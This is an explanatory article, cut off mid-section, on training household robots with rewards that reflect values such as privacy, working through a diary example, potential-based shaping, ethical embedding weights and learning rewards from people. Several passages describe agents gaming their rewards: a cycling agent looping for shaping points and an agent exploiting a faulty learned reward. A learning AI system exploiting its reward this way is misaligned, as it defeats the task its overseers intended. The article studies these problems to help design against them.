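# Rewarding household robots for behaviour that reflects human values

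## Household robots and how reward shapes what they do

Household robots do domestic work such as vacuuming, folding laundry or clearing a table. Robot vacuum cleaners have done one such job for years, but newer robots have arms, cameras and software that learns, and their makers intend them to do most chores. These robots work around people's letters, medicines and unmade beds, so behaving well involves more than finishing the chore. One proposal is to reward them, in training or in use, for behaviour that reflects human values such as privacy, safety and respect for a person's choices. A reward is a number that a learning robot receives for what it does, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The hope is that a robot rewarded for leaving private things alone will keep doing so in homes its designers never saw.

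In *Users' Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots*, Abbo and Belpaeme argue that understanding human values matters particularly for robots in the home, because private life is more intimate and its social structures are looser. They add that people tend to see intention behind a robot's actions. A humanoid that picks up a diary, for example, looks nosy whatever its software computed. In *RobotValues*, a benchmark for the planning software of household robots, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) observe that researchers often judge these robots on task completion, although everyday situations can call for putting a person's autonomy or social appropriateness ahead of the task.

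Rewards are one of several ways to make household robots' behaviour reflect human values. Others include explicit rules, written principles, hard limits on harm and regulation. Sthithpragya Gupta, a roboticist at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, wants regulatory frameworks "on who operates a robot and how", he says in NHPR's *'Self-aware' robots can learn complex tasks by watching humans* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR.

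### The diary on the desk

Suppose a parent asks a robot to tidy a teenager's room. The teenager's diary lies open on the desk, among mugs and schoolbooks. The robot can clear everything, including the diary, or clear the rest and leave the diary where it is, or ask first.

The designers have fixed a task reward, the part of the reward that measures whether the chore gets done. Clearing everything off the desk earns 10 points. Leaving the diary earns 8, because the parent wanted a clear desk, and asking first earns 7, because asking takes time and interrupts somebody. Nobody chose these numbers to invade anyone's privacy.

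### How reward becomes behaviour

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that uses numbers like these to train behaviour. The *state* is the situation at one moment: where the objects are, how the robot's arms are positioned, and what the person has asked for. An *action* is what the robot does next, and a reward follows it. The *policy* is the learned mapping from what the robot perceives to what it does, usually in the form of probabilities. It relies on perception because the robot never has access to the whole state. For example, its cameras can show an open notebook with handwriting in it, but not whose it is or whether the owner would mind.

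Training runs as a loop. The robot acts, in simulation or among real furniture, a program records the rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions with better-than-average results become more likely. For the diary one can do the sums by hand. Let the policy start with no inclination at all and give each option a chance of one in three, so that the average reward is (10 + 8 + 7) / 3, or about 8.33. A common family of methods, policy gradients, keeps a score *s* for each option and converts the scores into probabilities: the chance of an option is *e* to the power of its score, divided by the sum of that quantity over all the options. Each update then changes a score by

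Δs = α × p × (r − r̄)

where α is the step size, p the option's present probability, r its reward and r̄ the average reward. With α = 1, a single update has this effect:

| Option | Task points | Gap from average | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear everything | 10 | +1.67 | 33% | 53% |
| Leave the diary | 8 | −0.33 | 33% | 27% |
| Ask first | 7 | −1.33 | 33% | 20% |

Further updates push the policy in the same direction until the robot clears the whole desk almost every time. (A real robot has to estimate the averages from noisy trials, so it learns less steadily.) The two-point lead of clearing over leaving affects how fast this happens, but a lead of a tenth of a point would eventually produce the same policy. With task reward alone, the robot therefore learns to intrude without any representation of the diary as private.

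Most chores take many steps, and the reward may arrive only at the last. The algorithm therefore works with the *discounted return*, the sum of all the rewards to come with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a job that earns 10 points on the third step has a return of 10 × 0.9², or 8.1. Taking two more steps to ask for permission lowers that to 10 × 0.9⁴, about 6.6. If γ is 0.99, the same pause lowers the return by only about 0.2 points. An engineer who picks a discount factor with speed in mind may therefore determine how much asking a question reduces the return, without having considered that effect. In the diary example, the figures 10, 8 and 7 are whole returns, with any delay already discounted.

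The points shape the robot's behaviour while it is learning. Once trained, a robot usually acts on a fixed policy and receives no reward as it moves around the bedroom. Rewarding it "in use" is more ambitious, because the robot has to keep learning in the home while a person or program keeps scoring it.

### Values, preferences and norms

A value is something people hold to be important across many situations, as privacy is at the desk, in the bathroom and in the post. A preference belongs to a particular person and a particular choice, such as a teenager liking her pens in the left-hand drawer. In *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Newman (2024) describes how people could have an almost endless range of preferences about setting a table or loading a dishwasher, before the robot has watched anyone do it.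 A norm is an explicit statement of what is required, permitted or forbidden in a situation, such as a house rule that nobody touches another person's diary without permission.

Norms, values and preferences can differ. The norm about diaries serves the value of privacy, but privacy would still matter in a family that had never stated the rule. The parent might prefer that the robot move the diary, or even read it, which would conflict with that value. Methods that learn from people do not always distinguish between the three. Yuan (2022) describes inverse reinforcement learning as a way to learn human values in specific tasks. The algorithm assumes that a human expert acts more or less optimally and infers the reward function that guides the demonstration. If such a method were applied to one person's desk, it might well learn a preference about where the pens go, which would then be mislabelled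 as a value.

In the study *From labs to living rooms*, participants were most willing to tolerate a humanoid robot that infringed on freedom and least willing to accept one that violated norms, with privacy in between. They also took longer to respond as the violations became more severe. This ordering must depend a good deal on which violations the researchers chose to describe, so it would be rash to base fixed weights on it. Still, it gives a designer reason to worry about a robot that scores well on privacy but breaks a house rule. Norms are also hard to teach. Sharmita Dey of ETH Zurich, interviewed in Nautilus' *How to Build a Trustworthy Robot* (2026), lists learning norms "across cultures and contexts" among the biggest design problems for robots that work with people. She says data on physical interaction are tedious to collect, whereas language models could draw on the internet.

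### Planner, controller and four points of entry

Many current robot designs use separate models to decide what to do and to carry it out. The planner is a vision-language model, which is similar to a chatbot and takes in images as well as text. It decides what the robot should do next, such as taking a mug to the kitchen. The controller is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements, such as gripping the mug's handle.

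*Pure Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than three hundred studies, describes how a typical VLA works. Software converts the images and the instruction into tokens, the small units that language models process, and adds tokens for the state of the robot's body. The model then generates action tokens one after another, which become a sequence of control commands. Feedback from the sensors goes back into the model, and the cycle repeats. Some systems in the survey add a higher-level planner. DexGraspVLA, for example, combines vision-language planning with a separate generator of grasping movements. Other systems use a single model to turn camera images into motor commands.

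In a two-part robot, the planner decides whether to clear the diary away, leave it or ask, and the controller carries out an instruction such as "pick up the notebook". A single model may have no separate step for this decision, and whatever it has learned about diaries then shows only in where it moves its hand. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety, interpretability and alignment with human values "remain largely unresolved" for general-purpose VLAs that generate actions token by token.

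Human values can enter a robot like this through the training data, the reward, the prompt and a check at run time. Training data come first because many controllers start by imitating people. Zhang and colleagues describe Open X-Embodiment, a collection of 22 robot datasets covering 527 skills, and list Octo, a widely used controller, as trained by imitation without any reward. If the people who demonstrated tidying always worked around open notebooks, a robot might learn to do the same without being rewarded for it.

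The second point is the reward, which is the one the proposal concerns. Designers can add a value term, which scores whether behaviour fits a human value, or they can track harm separately as a safety cost and keep it under a limit. The third is the prompt, the text given to the planner before it makes any decisions. It may contain a single house rule or a whole constitution, which is a set of principles in ordinary language. Finally, a run-time check blocks any proposed action that breaks a rule, however highly the policy rates it. Training data and reward usually shape the policy before the robot arrives, while a prompt or a check can be changed in an afternoon.

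### What is in homes in late 2026

Robots for general housework were only beginning to reach customers in late 2026. The best documented is NEO, a humanoid from 1X, an American company with Norwegian roots. SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* lists it as 168 centimetres tall and 30 kilograms, with a soft body and knitted suit to make contact with people safer. Merritt's (2026) *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* gives its battery life as four hours. 1X opened pre-orders at the end of October 2025, and its product page, *NEO*, lists a $200 deposit and US deliveries starting in 2026. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* reports that 1X plans to deliver by December but has not specified which functions will work without human help at launch. Such pre-orders and plans are not yet evidence of widespread use in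 homes, as Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* cautions.

Two other services have gone further, according to the companies. Maule reports in *Have your say* that the Chinese firm UniX AI has announced commercial deliveries of Panther, a wheeled humanoid that can make a bed, clean a toilet and fry an egg. In San Francisco, Tau Robotics hires out robots at $30 an hour to vacuum, wipe counters and take out the rubbish, in a pilot open to 1,000 homes. PrimeBOT, another Chinese company, began delivering "personal robots" in seven cities on 1 October and soon afterwards announced its 10,000th unit, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. That figure counts robots built, and they may be more companions than cleaners. Tesla has started producing its Optimus humanoid in California, and Owens (2026),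 in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, cites Elon Musk as saying that customer shipments could be ready in 2027.

Household robots are still only modestly skilled at chores. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reported that folding one towel still ranked among the trickiest tasks for robots in December. The most informative result comes from a company trial, so it is weak evidence of how robots perform for customers. Market Business News reports that the Californian firm Figure tested its humanoids on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes where they had never trained. They completed 56% of the trials, against 9% for a model that had not learned from Figure's dataset of human behaviour. Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. That is a strict standard for competence, but by itself it would not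 show whether the robot had moved a diary along the way.

### Who is steering

Human operators supply part of the skill that NEO demonstrates. In an early press trial that SMARTmania describes, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and almost fell over while closing a dishwasher. A person in a virtual-reality headset was directing every movement. 1X openly sells this as a feature called Expert Mode. The first owners get a robot that can do basic tasks alone, with cooking locked entirely. For tasks the robot does not know, the owner schedules a session and gives a 1X employee in the United States remote access by voice or phone. Rings of light where the robot's ears would be change colour while the employee is connected.

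Some companies are less open. Maule warns that a person quietly steers some "autonomous" home robots through the difficult parts. She does not name the makers, so it is unclear how much UniX AI and Tau Robotics depend on remote operators.

The operator, like the robot, can see into the teenager's bedroom. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and lets owners mark places where the robot may not go. SMARTmania points out that blurring a face doesn't hide the letters on a table, and it wouldn't hide an open diary either. Forbidding rooms is a blunt check at run time, because a robot that may not enter the bathroom will not clean it either. Closing the bedroom to the robot would keep the diary safe but leave the desk as it was.

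Each expert session also supplies training data that improves the model NEO runs on. Bernt Børnich, the head of 1X, describes a kind of social contract in which people who buy the robot in 2026 contribute data from their homes, although the company says NEO works without such sharing. The robot could therefore learn how to treat private objects partly from what the operators do with them.

### What the robots earn reward for

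1X describes NEO's learning mainly in terms of models and data. On its product page, the company says that Redwood AI, its general-purpose model, lets NEO learn and repeat tasks, and that remote experts can teach it new abilities. In a press release, 1X attributes the robot's newer behaviour to a world model, which predicts how a scene will develop. No confirmed case has emerged of a maker rewarding a home robot for respecting privacy or any other human value, though 1X, UniX AI or Tau Robotics may be doing so.

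Laboratory work shows more clearly what researchers have robots optimise. In *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used videos of people to train three models: a policy, a dynamics model that predicts how an action will change the scene, and a value model. In reinforcement learning, "value" ordinarily means expected future reward, not human values, and this value model estimates how close a situation is to task success. When a robot failed in a recoverable way, the trained models generated and ranked corrective actions, and the corrections were then used to train the next version of the policy. Success rose from 40% to 81% across seven real-world tasks, on a mobile robot and a fixed arm, without human intervention.

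This large gain came from a score that measures only progress on the task. A similar score for clearing the teenager's desk would rise with each object the robot moved, and the diary would count the same as any other object.

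## Writing a value into the reward

If the task reward treats a diary like any other object, a designer can add a value term that treats it differently. The designer leaves the task reward unchanged and trains the robot as before, but on the sum of the two terms.

A good argument for writing a value into the reward is that a list of rules will always be incomplete. A family's rule against touching diaries does not cover bank statements, a phone lighting up with a message or a pregnancy test in the bathroom bin, and nobody will think of everything. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) argue that an open world contains infinitely many undesirable outcomes, so a capable agent can defeat the purpose of a set of rules without breaking any of them. A score for intrusion can cover objects that nobody listed, if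 whatever computes the score recognises them. Al Nahian and colleagues also argue that keeping the two rewards separate lets the engineer who designs the task concentrate on the task.

Scores can also be traded against each other. If a vase tips over and water spreads towards the diary, a robot under a flat ban on touching the diary would let it soak, but a robot with a value term could move it if saving it were worth more than the penalty for intruding. *HAVA* (2025), which presents a method for weighing norms against a task, similarly argues that an agent that cannot avoid breaking some norm should break a minor social one and keep the safety and legal ones. Numerical scores let the agent compare how serious each breach is.

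### The arithmetic of the weight

The proposal in its simplest form is one line:

total reward = task reward + w × value term

The weight w sets how many task points one point of value is worth. In the diary example, clearing everything earned 10 task points, leaving the diary earned 8, and asking first earned 7. If the value term is −1 for clearing everything (an intrusion), 0 for leaving the diary and +1 for asking first, the total rewards are 10 − w, 8 and 7 + w.

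| Weight w | Clear everything | Leave the diary | Ask first | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 7 | Clear |
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 8 | Clear |
| 1.5 | 8.5 | 8 | 8.5 | Clear and ask tie |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 9 | Ask |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 10 | Ask |

Asking scores higher than clearing when 7 + w is greater than 10 − w, or when w exceeds 1.5. At w = 3, asking totals 10 and clearing totals 7, the reverse of their original task points, so the same training update now favours asking as strongly as it favoured clearing before.

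A penalty alone never makes asking the robot's best choice, though many designers would think of a penalty first because rewarding good manners seems odd. If the value term scores intrusion at −1 and everything else at 0, the totals are 10 − w for intruding, 8 for leaving the diary and 7 for asking. Leaving wins once w exceeds 2, and asking always earns one point less than leaving. Above that weight, the robot keeps away from the diary and never finds out whether the teenager would have liked it put in a drawer.

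With the bonus for asking, however, leaving the diary never has the highest total, whatever the weight. A robot that cleared everything half the time and asked the other half would average 8.5 task points and a value score of 0, while leaving the diary scores 8 and 0. An option that scores worse than a mixture of two others in this way can never have the highest weighted sum. To make leaving a possible outcome, the designer has to change the scores as well as the weight. For example, a value score of +0.5 for leaving would give it the highest total at weights between about 1.33 and 2.

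The weight only has meaning relative to the scale of the task reward. If the engineers multiplied all the task points by ten, asking would need a weight above 15. A change in circumstances can also change the weight needed. Suppose the spreading water raises the task points for clearing to 14, because the robot now saves the diary as well, and the other figures stay the same. At w = 3 the robot moves the diary, which scores 11 points against 10 for asking. At w = 4 it stops to ask while the water spreads. Both weights produce the same behaviour on a dry desk, so a designer who tested only dry desks would have no reason to prefer either.

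### Why potential-based shaping cannot help

Engineers often add extra rewards to a task, but usually to speed up learning. They call this reward shaping. A robot that earns points only for a finished desk may try thousands of useless movements before it earns any, so the engineer also gives it a small reward for each step in the right direction.

Writing a value into the reward can go badly wrong. In his lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 at the goal. If it also earns 3 points for each move towards the goal, it gains 2 points overall when it moves forward and loses 1 when it moves back. It then gains a point from every round trip, so it scores highest by going back and forth forever and never reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm met the same problem in 1998, when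 they rewarded a learning agent for cycling towards a goal but did not punish it for cycling away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the robot for the change in potential when it moves from a state *s* to the next state *s′*:

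F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. If F takes this form, the new reward has the same best policies as the original. If the potential in the bicycle example rises by 3 with each move towards the goal, going forward still gains 3 extra points, but going back now loses 3, so a round trip gains nothing extra.

This happens because the potentials cancel. With γ = 1, the extra rewards along a path add up to (Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + …. Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so only the potentials of the start and the end remain. All policies begin in the same state, and the end of the job counts as a single final state, usually with a potential of 0. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. This also holds with discounting. As Klassen points out, the argument also covers policies that are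 nearly best, which matters because a real robot rarely finds the exact optimum.

Suppose a designer tried to protect the diary in this way. The room has a potential of 0 while the diary is undisturbed and −3 once it has been moved, so the robot loses 3 points by moving it. But when the job ends, the potential goes back to 0 and the robot regains the 3 points. Clearing everything therefore still returns 10, which is still the highest total.

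A value term that must overrule the task therefore cannot take this form, because it has to change which policy is best, and potential-based shaping never does. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve the best policy is multiplying the whole reward by a positive number. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies. A designer who writes privacy into the reward needs a term that can change the best policy, but loses the theorem's protection against unintended changes. For instance, a robot that earned a bonus for every question might keep asking about the diary.

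Potentials can still help with training once the value term is in place. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested them on a humanoid robot and found that they sped up learning only marginally, but were much less sensitive to their scale than ordinary shaping terms. The value term lacks this tolerance, so its scale has to be right.

### Calculating a weight that is large enough

Abel, MacGlashan and Littman proposed reinforcement learning as a framework for ethical decision making in 2016, and Wu and Lin published another early design for rewarding ethical conduct soon afterwards. In his Barcelona doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, Rodríguez Soto (2023) cites both among the examples of a common approach and objects that it usually comes without a formal guarantee that the agent will learn to behave ethically. He and his colleagues had already developed a way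 to provide that guarantee, which they call ethical embedding, in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022).

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define a moral value as having a normative part, which is a set of norms, and an evaluative part, which scores actions from −1 (strongly demoting the value) to +1 (strongly promoting it). The two parts must agree, so a prohibited action must have a negative score and an obligatory one must score zero or higher. They use both parts because some actions are good without being required, and norms alone don't capture these. For example, if a household's only norm is that nobody moves a teenager's diary without permission, asking her about it might be good but not required.

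Both parts then become rewards. Every breach of a norm earns −1, whether the agent does something forbidden or fails to do something obligatory. A praiseworthy action earns its positive score. An action that is blameworthy but permitted earns 0, so that the reward does not restrict the agent more than the norms do. The ethical reward is the sum of the two parts. For the diary, this gives −1 for moving it, 0 for leaving it and +1 for asking.

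The agent now has two objectives, its task and the value. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call a policy ethical if it never breaks a norm and collects as much praise as possible. They want the agent to learn the ethical policy that does the task best, so they look for the smallest weight w at which every policy that maximises the weighted sum is ethical and does the task as well as any ethical policy can. They prefer the smallest w because it keeps the learning environment closest to the original.

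The calculation has three steps, and the diary is small enough to show them:

1. List the policies by their task return and their ethical return, and keep only those that win for at least one positive weight. These form what mathematicians call the convex hull. Clearing (10, −1) and asking (7, +1) stay in, while leaving (8, 0) drops out for the reason given above.
2. From the remaining policies, take the one with the highest ethical return, which is asking, and the one with the next highest, which is clearing.
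3. Find the weight at which their totals are equal. Here 7 + w = 10 − w gives 1.5, and any larger weight will do.

The first step matters because comparing asking directly with leaving would wrongly suggest that any weight above 1 is enough. At w = 1.2, the robot would still clear everything, by 8.8 points to 8.2.

The test environment is a small simulation called the public civility game. Two agents set off for work, and the one on the left finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which is quick but hurts the other agent if it lands there, or carry it to a bin. Reaching the destination earns 20 points and every other step costs 1. Hitting the other agent earns an ethical reward of −1 and using the bin earns +1. Three policies survived the first step of the calculation:

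| Policy | Task return | Ethical return | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throws the rubbish regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
| Regimented: never hits the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Ethical: always uses the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

With weights between 5.2 and 7, the agent follows the norm but does not do all the good it could. The upper limit is 7 because, in the last two rows, 0.59 + 0.24w is greater than 1.43 + 0.12w only when w is greater than 7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight to 7.1 and trained the agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state. The agent's returns settled at those of the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

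A weight of 7 looks high for a detour to a bin, but much of it is due to the low discount factor of 0.7. The returns in the table match a journey of four steps for the unethical policy and six for the ethical one, and at 0.7 the two extra steps remove most of the task return. The "smallest ethical weight" therefore depends on the discount factor, as does the return lost by pausing to ask permission.

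The guarantee depends on several conditions. An ethical policy must exist, meaning the robot can keep every norm and still do the most praiseworthy thing. Otherwise, because praise and penalties are added together, a good deed can outweigh a breach. The norms must also not contradict each other. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set moral dilemmas aside, following Stuart Russell's argument that where good reasons support every option, a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. That may be fair for rare dilemmas, but a household with a parent and a teenager can produce contradictory norms on any ordinary day.

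The proof also assumes that the world has finitely many states and that the learning algorithm finds the best policy. Q-learning does so in a small simulation if it runs for long enough, but a large neural network that controls an arm from camera images is not guaranteed to. Most importantly, the proof assumes that the labels are correct. The simulation always detects when rubbish hits somebody, but a robot in a bedroom has to judge from an image whether a notebook is a diary, and if it judges wrongly, no choice of weight will correct the mistake.

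Ethical embedding also loses part of the appeal of scoring, because it chooses w so that the task can never outweigh the value. The weighted sum then behaves much like a strict priority. In the spilled vase example, the method would require a weight above 3.5, and the robot would ask permission while the diary got wet. The designer could prevent this by scoring a rescue as praiseworthy, but would then have to foresee the spill, which the reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

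Later work keeps the strict priority and applies it to more values. The thesis tests the method on a conversational agent that conducts surveys, which learned to question a simulated user respectfully while still gathering information. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, extend the guarantee to several values at once. Their example is an autonomous vehicle with the values of safety, comfort and achievement (the vehicle's own goal). The vehicle learned different behaviour depending on how the researchers ordered the three. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) points out that this series of papers assumes that the values form a complete ranking and that achievement never comes first. The second assumption is reasonable for a robot tidying a bedroom, but the first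 means that a family would have to decide in advance whether privacy always outranks safety or the other way round.

### A classifier trained on a comic strip

Ethical embedding calculates the weight, but a person still has to score the actions. Al Nahian and colleagues did the scoring with a classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip in which Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well, so the characters' names label the behaviour as bad or good. Given a description such as "He finished his chores before playing", the classifier produces one score for how normative the behaviour seems, meaning how well it conforms to what a society expects, and another for how non-normative it seems. It was up to 90% accurate on the comic strip, and 83% and 85% accurate on two other collections of text that it had not trained on.

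Al Nahian and colleagues tested agents in three text worlds, where the program describes a situation in words and the agent chooses from a list of commands. In Playground World, a child getting ready for a team game can help or annoy teammates, without losing any reward by behaving well. In Superhero World, the agent has to stop a bank robbery, and the quickest way involves beating an informant and shooting the robbers. In Clerk World, the agent works in a post office and earns points for stamping forms. It loses the reward for one form each time it helps a customer or colleague, which makes this world the closest of the three to the diary problem.

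Two of the agents multiply the task reward by a score from the classifier instead of combining the two in a weighted sum. GG-pos uses the normative score, and GG-mix uses the normative score minus the non-normative one. Al Nahian and colleagues regard weighted sums as hard to tune, since a policy can favour one reward over the other or settle on a compromise that is neither well behaved nor able to finish the task. A third agent, GG-shaped, trains on the task reward alone and uses the classifier to re-rank the available actions at every step. This technique is called policy shaping and, despite its name, does not involve potentials. The fourth agent, the baseline, uses only the task reward.

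The researchers measured the share of each agent's actions that they had labelled as normative, averaged over five training runs. In Playground World, every agent earned the full task reward, but GG-pos and GG-shaped chose normative actions about 40% of the time, while the baseline learned to complete the task without them. In Superhero World, the baseline usually took the short, violent route. GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the peaceful route, and GG-shaped took it more than half the time.

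The order was reversed in Clerk World. GG-pos and GG-mix helped almost nobody, which Al Nahian and colleagues attribute to the normative reward being too small to make up for the lost forms. Their formula suggests a simpler explanation. Helping a customer earns no task reward, so multiplying that reward by any score still gives zero. A value term that only multiplies the task reward therefore cannot reward kindness outside the task, but an added term can. GG-shaped helped far more often but earned only about 40% of the highest task score observed.

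The agent that handled a real sacrifice best was therefore the one with no value written into its reward. It behaved well because a component adjusted its choices as it made them, which is closer to a run-time check than to a trained habit. The experiment is useful evidence that values can guide a learning agent, but weaker evidence for putting them in the reward.

The classifier was also quite unreliable outside the comic strip. To avoid bias in the wording, the researchers had 50 online workers write phrases describing the actions, and used three phrases for each action. On average, the classifier scored "annoy teammates" as clearly normative, at 0.345 against 0.218, and only slightly below "help teammates". It rated "shoot robbers" as more normative than not and "go south" as non-normative. The choice of words also changed the agent's behaviour, although the actions were the same. When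 GG-mix trained with one set of phrases at a time in Superhero World, it strongly preferred peaceful actions with two of the sets and mixed peaceful and violent ones with the third.

The paper's results rest on the researchers' own labels, and the online workers only wrote the phrases. The abstract describes the resulting policies as "perceived as being more normative", which could wrongly suggest that people watched the agents and rated them. *Practical AI Value Alignment Using Stories*, a later doctoral thesis (Al Nahian, 2023), adds classifiers that work on pictures as well as text, which a robot would need. The 2021 paper warns against using such models in real settings. The comic strip reflects Western manners of its time, and reversing the sign of the classifier's output would produce an agent that sought out bad behaviour.

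*HAVA* combines parts of both approaches. It accepts written norms alongside norms learned from data, and calculates a weight from the task reward and a few settings the designer chooses. Ablation tests, which remove one component at a time, indicate that well-aligned behaviour depended on including social norms and knowing how severe each violation was.

### Value terms for robots that move among people

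The closest successors in robotics concern how a robot moves past people. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) describes reward designs that combine a bonus for arriving with penalties for colliding, coming uncomfortably close to someone and breaking social norms. These designs encode a modest value, roughly consideration for other people's space, but they use the same weighted sum.

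*End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) gives a robot 1 point for reaching its goal, and deducts 0.05 for hitting an obstacle and 0.5 for hitting a person. Within 20 centimetres of a person, the robot also loses points every quarter of a second, and it loses more the closer it gets. At 10 centimetres the penalty is 0.0125 each time, or 0.05 a second. Standing that close to somebody for one second is therefore penalised as much as bumping into a chair, and it would take 20 seconds to cancel the reward for arriving. Unless a collision ends the trial, a robot that hits one person and still reaches its goal comes out half a point ahead. These figures may work well in training, where the robot learns from many encounters, but they are still judgements about how much a person's comfort is worth, and few residents would recognise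 them as such.

*SINRL* (2025) treats each person near the robot as a source of reward. A formula calculates each person's reward, subtracting points when the robot's speed differs from theirs or when it enters their personal space. The program adds up these scores for everyone within a set radius and combines them with the reward for efficient navigation.

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) provides evidence that such terms change behaviour. It trained two agents in a simulated game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. One agent had only the task reward, while the other had extra terms for being predictable, aligning its values with the other player's and taking account of which side had the advantage. The paper reports that the agent with the extra terms did about as well as a language model prompted with the same principles, while the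 task-only agent fell short of its language-model counterpart. This supports the approach's basic premise that considerate behaviour doesn't appear by itself when an agent optimises a task, although the game had only two players and a narrow choice of moves.

Personal space works well as a value term in the reward because a range sensor can measure how close the robot is to a person. No comparable sensor exists for privacy, so a classifier or a person has to score it. There is no known published trial of a weighted privacy term on a physical household robot.

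## Learning the reward from the people in the home

People usually know when somebody has invaded their privacy. A designer can therefore have the robot infer the reward from the people it works for, instead of writing a value into it by hand.

One reason to learn the reward from the people in the home is that a designer can know little about what they want. Households differ: one family leaves the bathroom door open, and in another nobody would touch anyone else's post. People also leave a lot out when asked directly. Dorsa Sadigh, a roboticist at Stanford University, told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that anyone on the street would ask a self-driving car for "collision avoidance", but that people turn out to have many other preferences. A car that puts safety above everything brakes so often that its passengers feel sick.

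The members of a household show what they value by how they act and what they tell the robot to do. A teenager shuts her diary when her father comes in, and if the robot carries it off, she tells it to put it back. Her choices show that she puts privacy ahead of a tidy desk, so she doesn't have to decide how many task points a breach of privacy is worth. In *Pack It My Way*, a study of robots that pack belongings, Kotapati, Gao and Lin (2026) argue that a resident knows which objects are fragile or belong together, while a remote expert may better understand what the robot's gripper can do. People may also want a say for its own sake. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) cites findings that users of assistive robots value control over how the robot helps them, and that full autonomy can make them feel they have lost some control.

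Residents can supply this information by praising or criticising the robot, by comparing two behaviours, or by doing the task themselves while it watches.

### Praise and criticism

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER in 2009. It learns from a person who watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval, for example by pressing one of two buttons. People react a moment late, so the program spreads each signal over the last few actions. It trains a model to predict how much approval an action would earn in a given state, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. If the model predicts −0.8 for clearing a diary away, +0.2 for leaving it and +0.6 for asking, the robot asks.

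TAMER treats each signal from a person as a full judgement of the action, with its consequences already taken into account, so it does not add up future rewards as ordinary reinforcement learning does. This avoids a problem with maximising total praise, where a robot could take a mug out of the cupboard and put it back for a second "well done", like the bicycle that gained points by going back and forth. But it is hard for the person watching to take every consequence into account. They may approve of a clear desk without noticing where the diary went.

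Praise can also be ambiguous. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, point out that an agent praised for moving a boulder out of somebody's way may learn that moving boulders is the goal. Similarly, a robot praised for lifting a wet mug off a diary might learn that it should handle diaries.

### Keeping the value when the praise stops

Nobody will praise a robot forever, which is a further problem if it keeps learning in the home. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner studied this in a simulated grid of 25 squares. In each episode, an agent had 20 steps to get around three obstacles to a green square. It lost 0.045 points for every move forward, and a simulated caregiver gave it 0.4 points when it arrived. Five moves forward therefore deducted 0.225 points, less than the caregiver gave.

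After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left and the agent went on learning. Its performance soon fell to zero, because moving forward now only lost points and the best policy was to stay put.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the agent a second network, which learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the state and the action. The agent received the real reward while the caregiver was present and the predicted reward after the caregiver left. It kept reaching the green square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner call this process value internalization, by analogy with children who keep behaving as their parents taught them.

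The inner reward also helped the agent learn in new surroundings. After training with one obstacle, the agent practised among five obstacles with no caregiver, and did significantly better than a copy that had stopped learning. It did not differ significantly from an agent that still received the caregiver's real rewards. In another test, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached the goal, which required the agent to move a boulder out of the way. The agent with the inner reward kept helping after the caregiver left.

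These results depended on enough feedback. When the researchers trained the inner reward on a twelfth of the data, the agent earned increasing inner reward while reaching the goal less often, because it had found loops that the faulty model scored highly. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready for independence when the benefit of one more piece of feedback would be smaller than the effort of giving it. A household would find that point hard to recognise, since robots with good and poor inner rewards might behave alike until the praise stopped.

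No human took part in these simulations. The caregiver was a formula, so its responses were not affected by tiredness or changes of mind, as a person's can be. The work shows that an agent can apply a learned reward in new situations, but reaching a green square is much easier to recognise than respecting somebody's privacy.

### Comparing two behaviours

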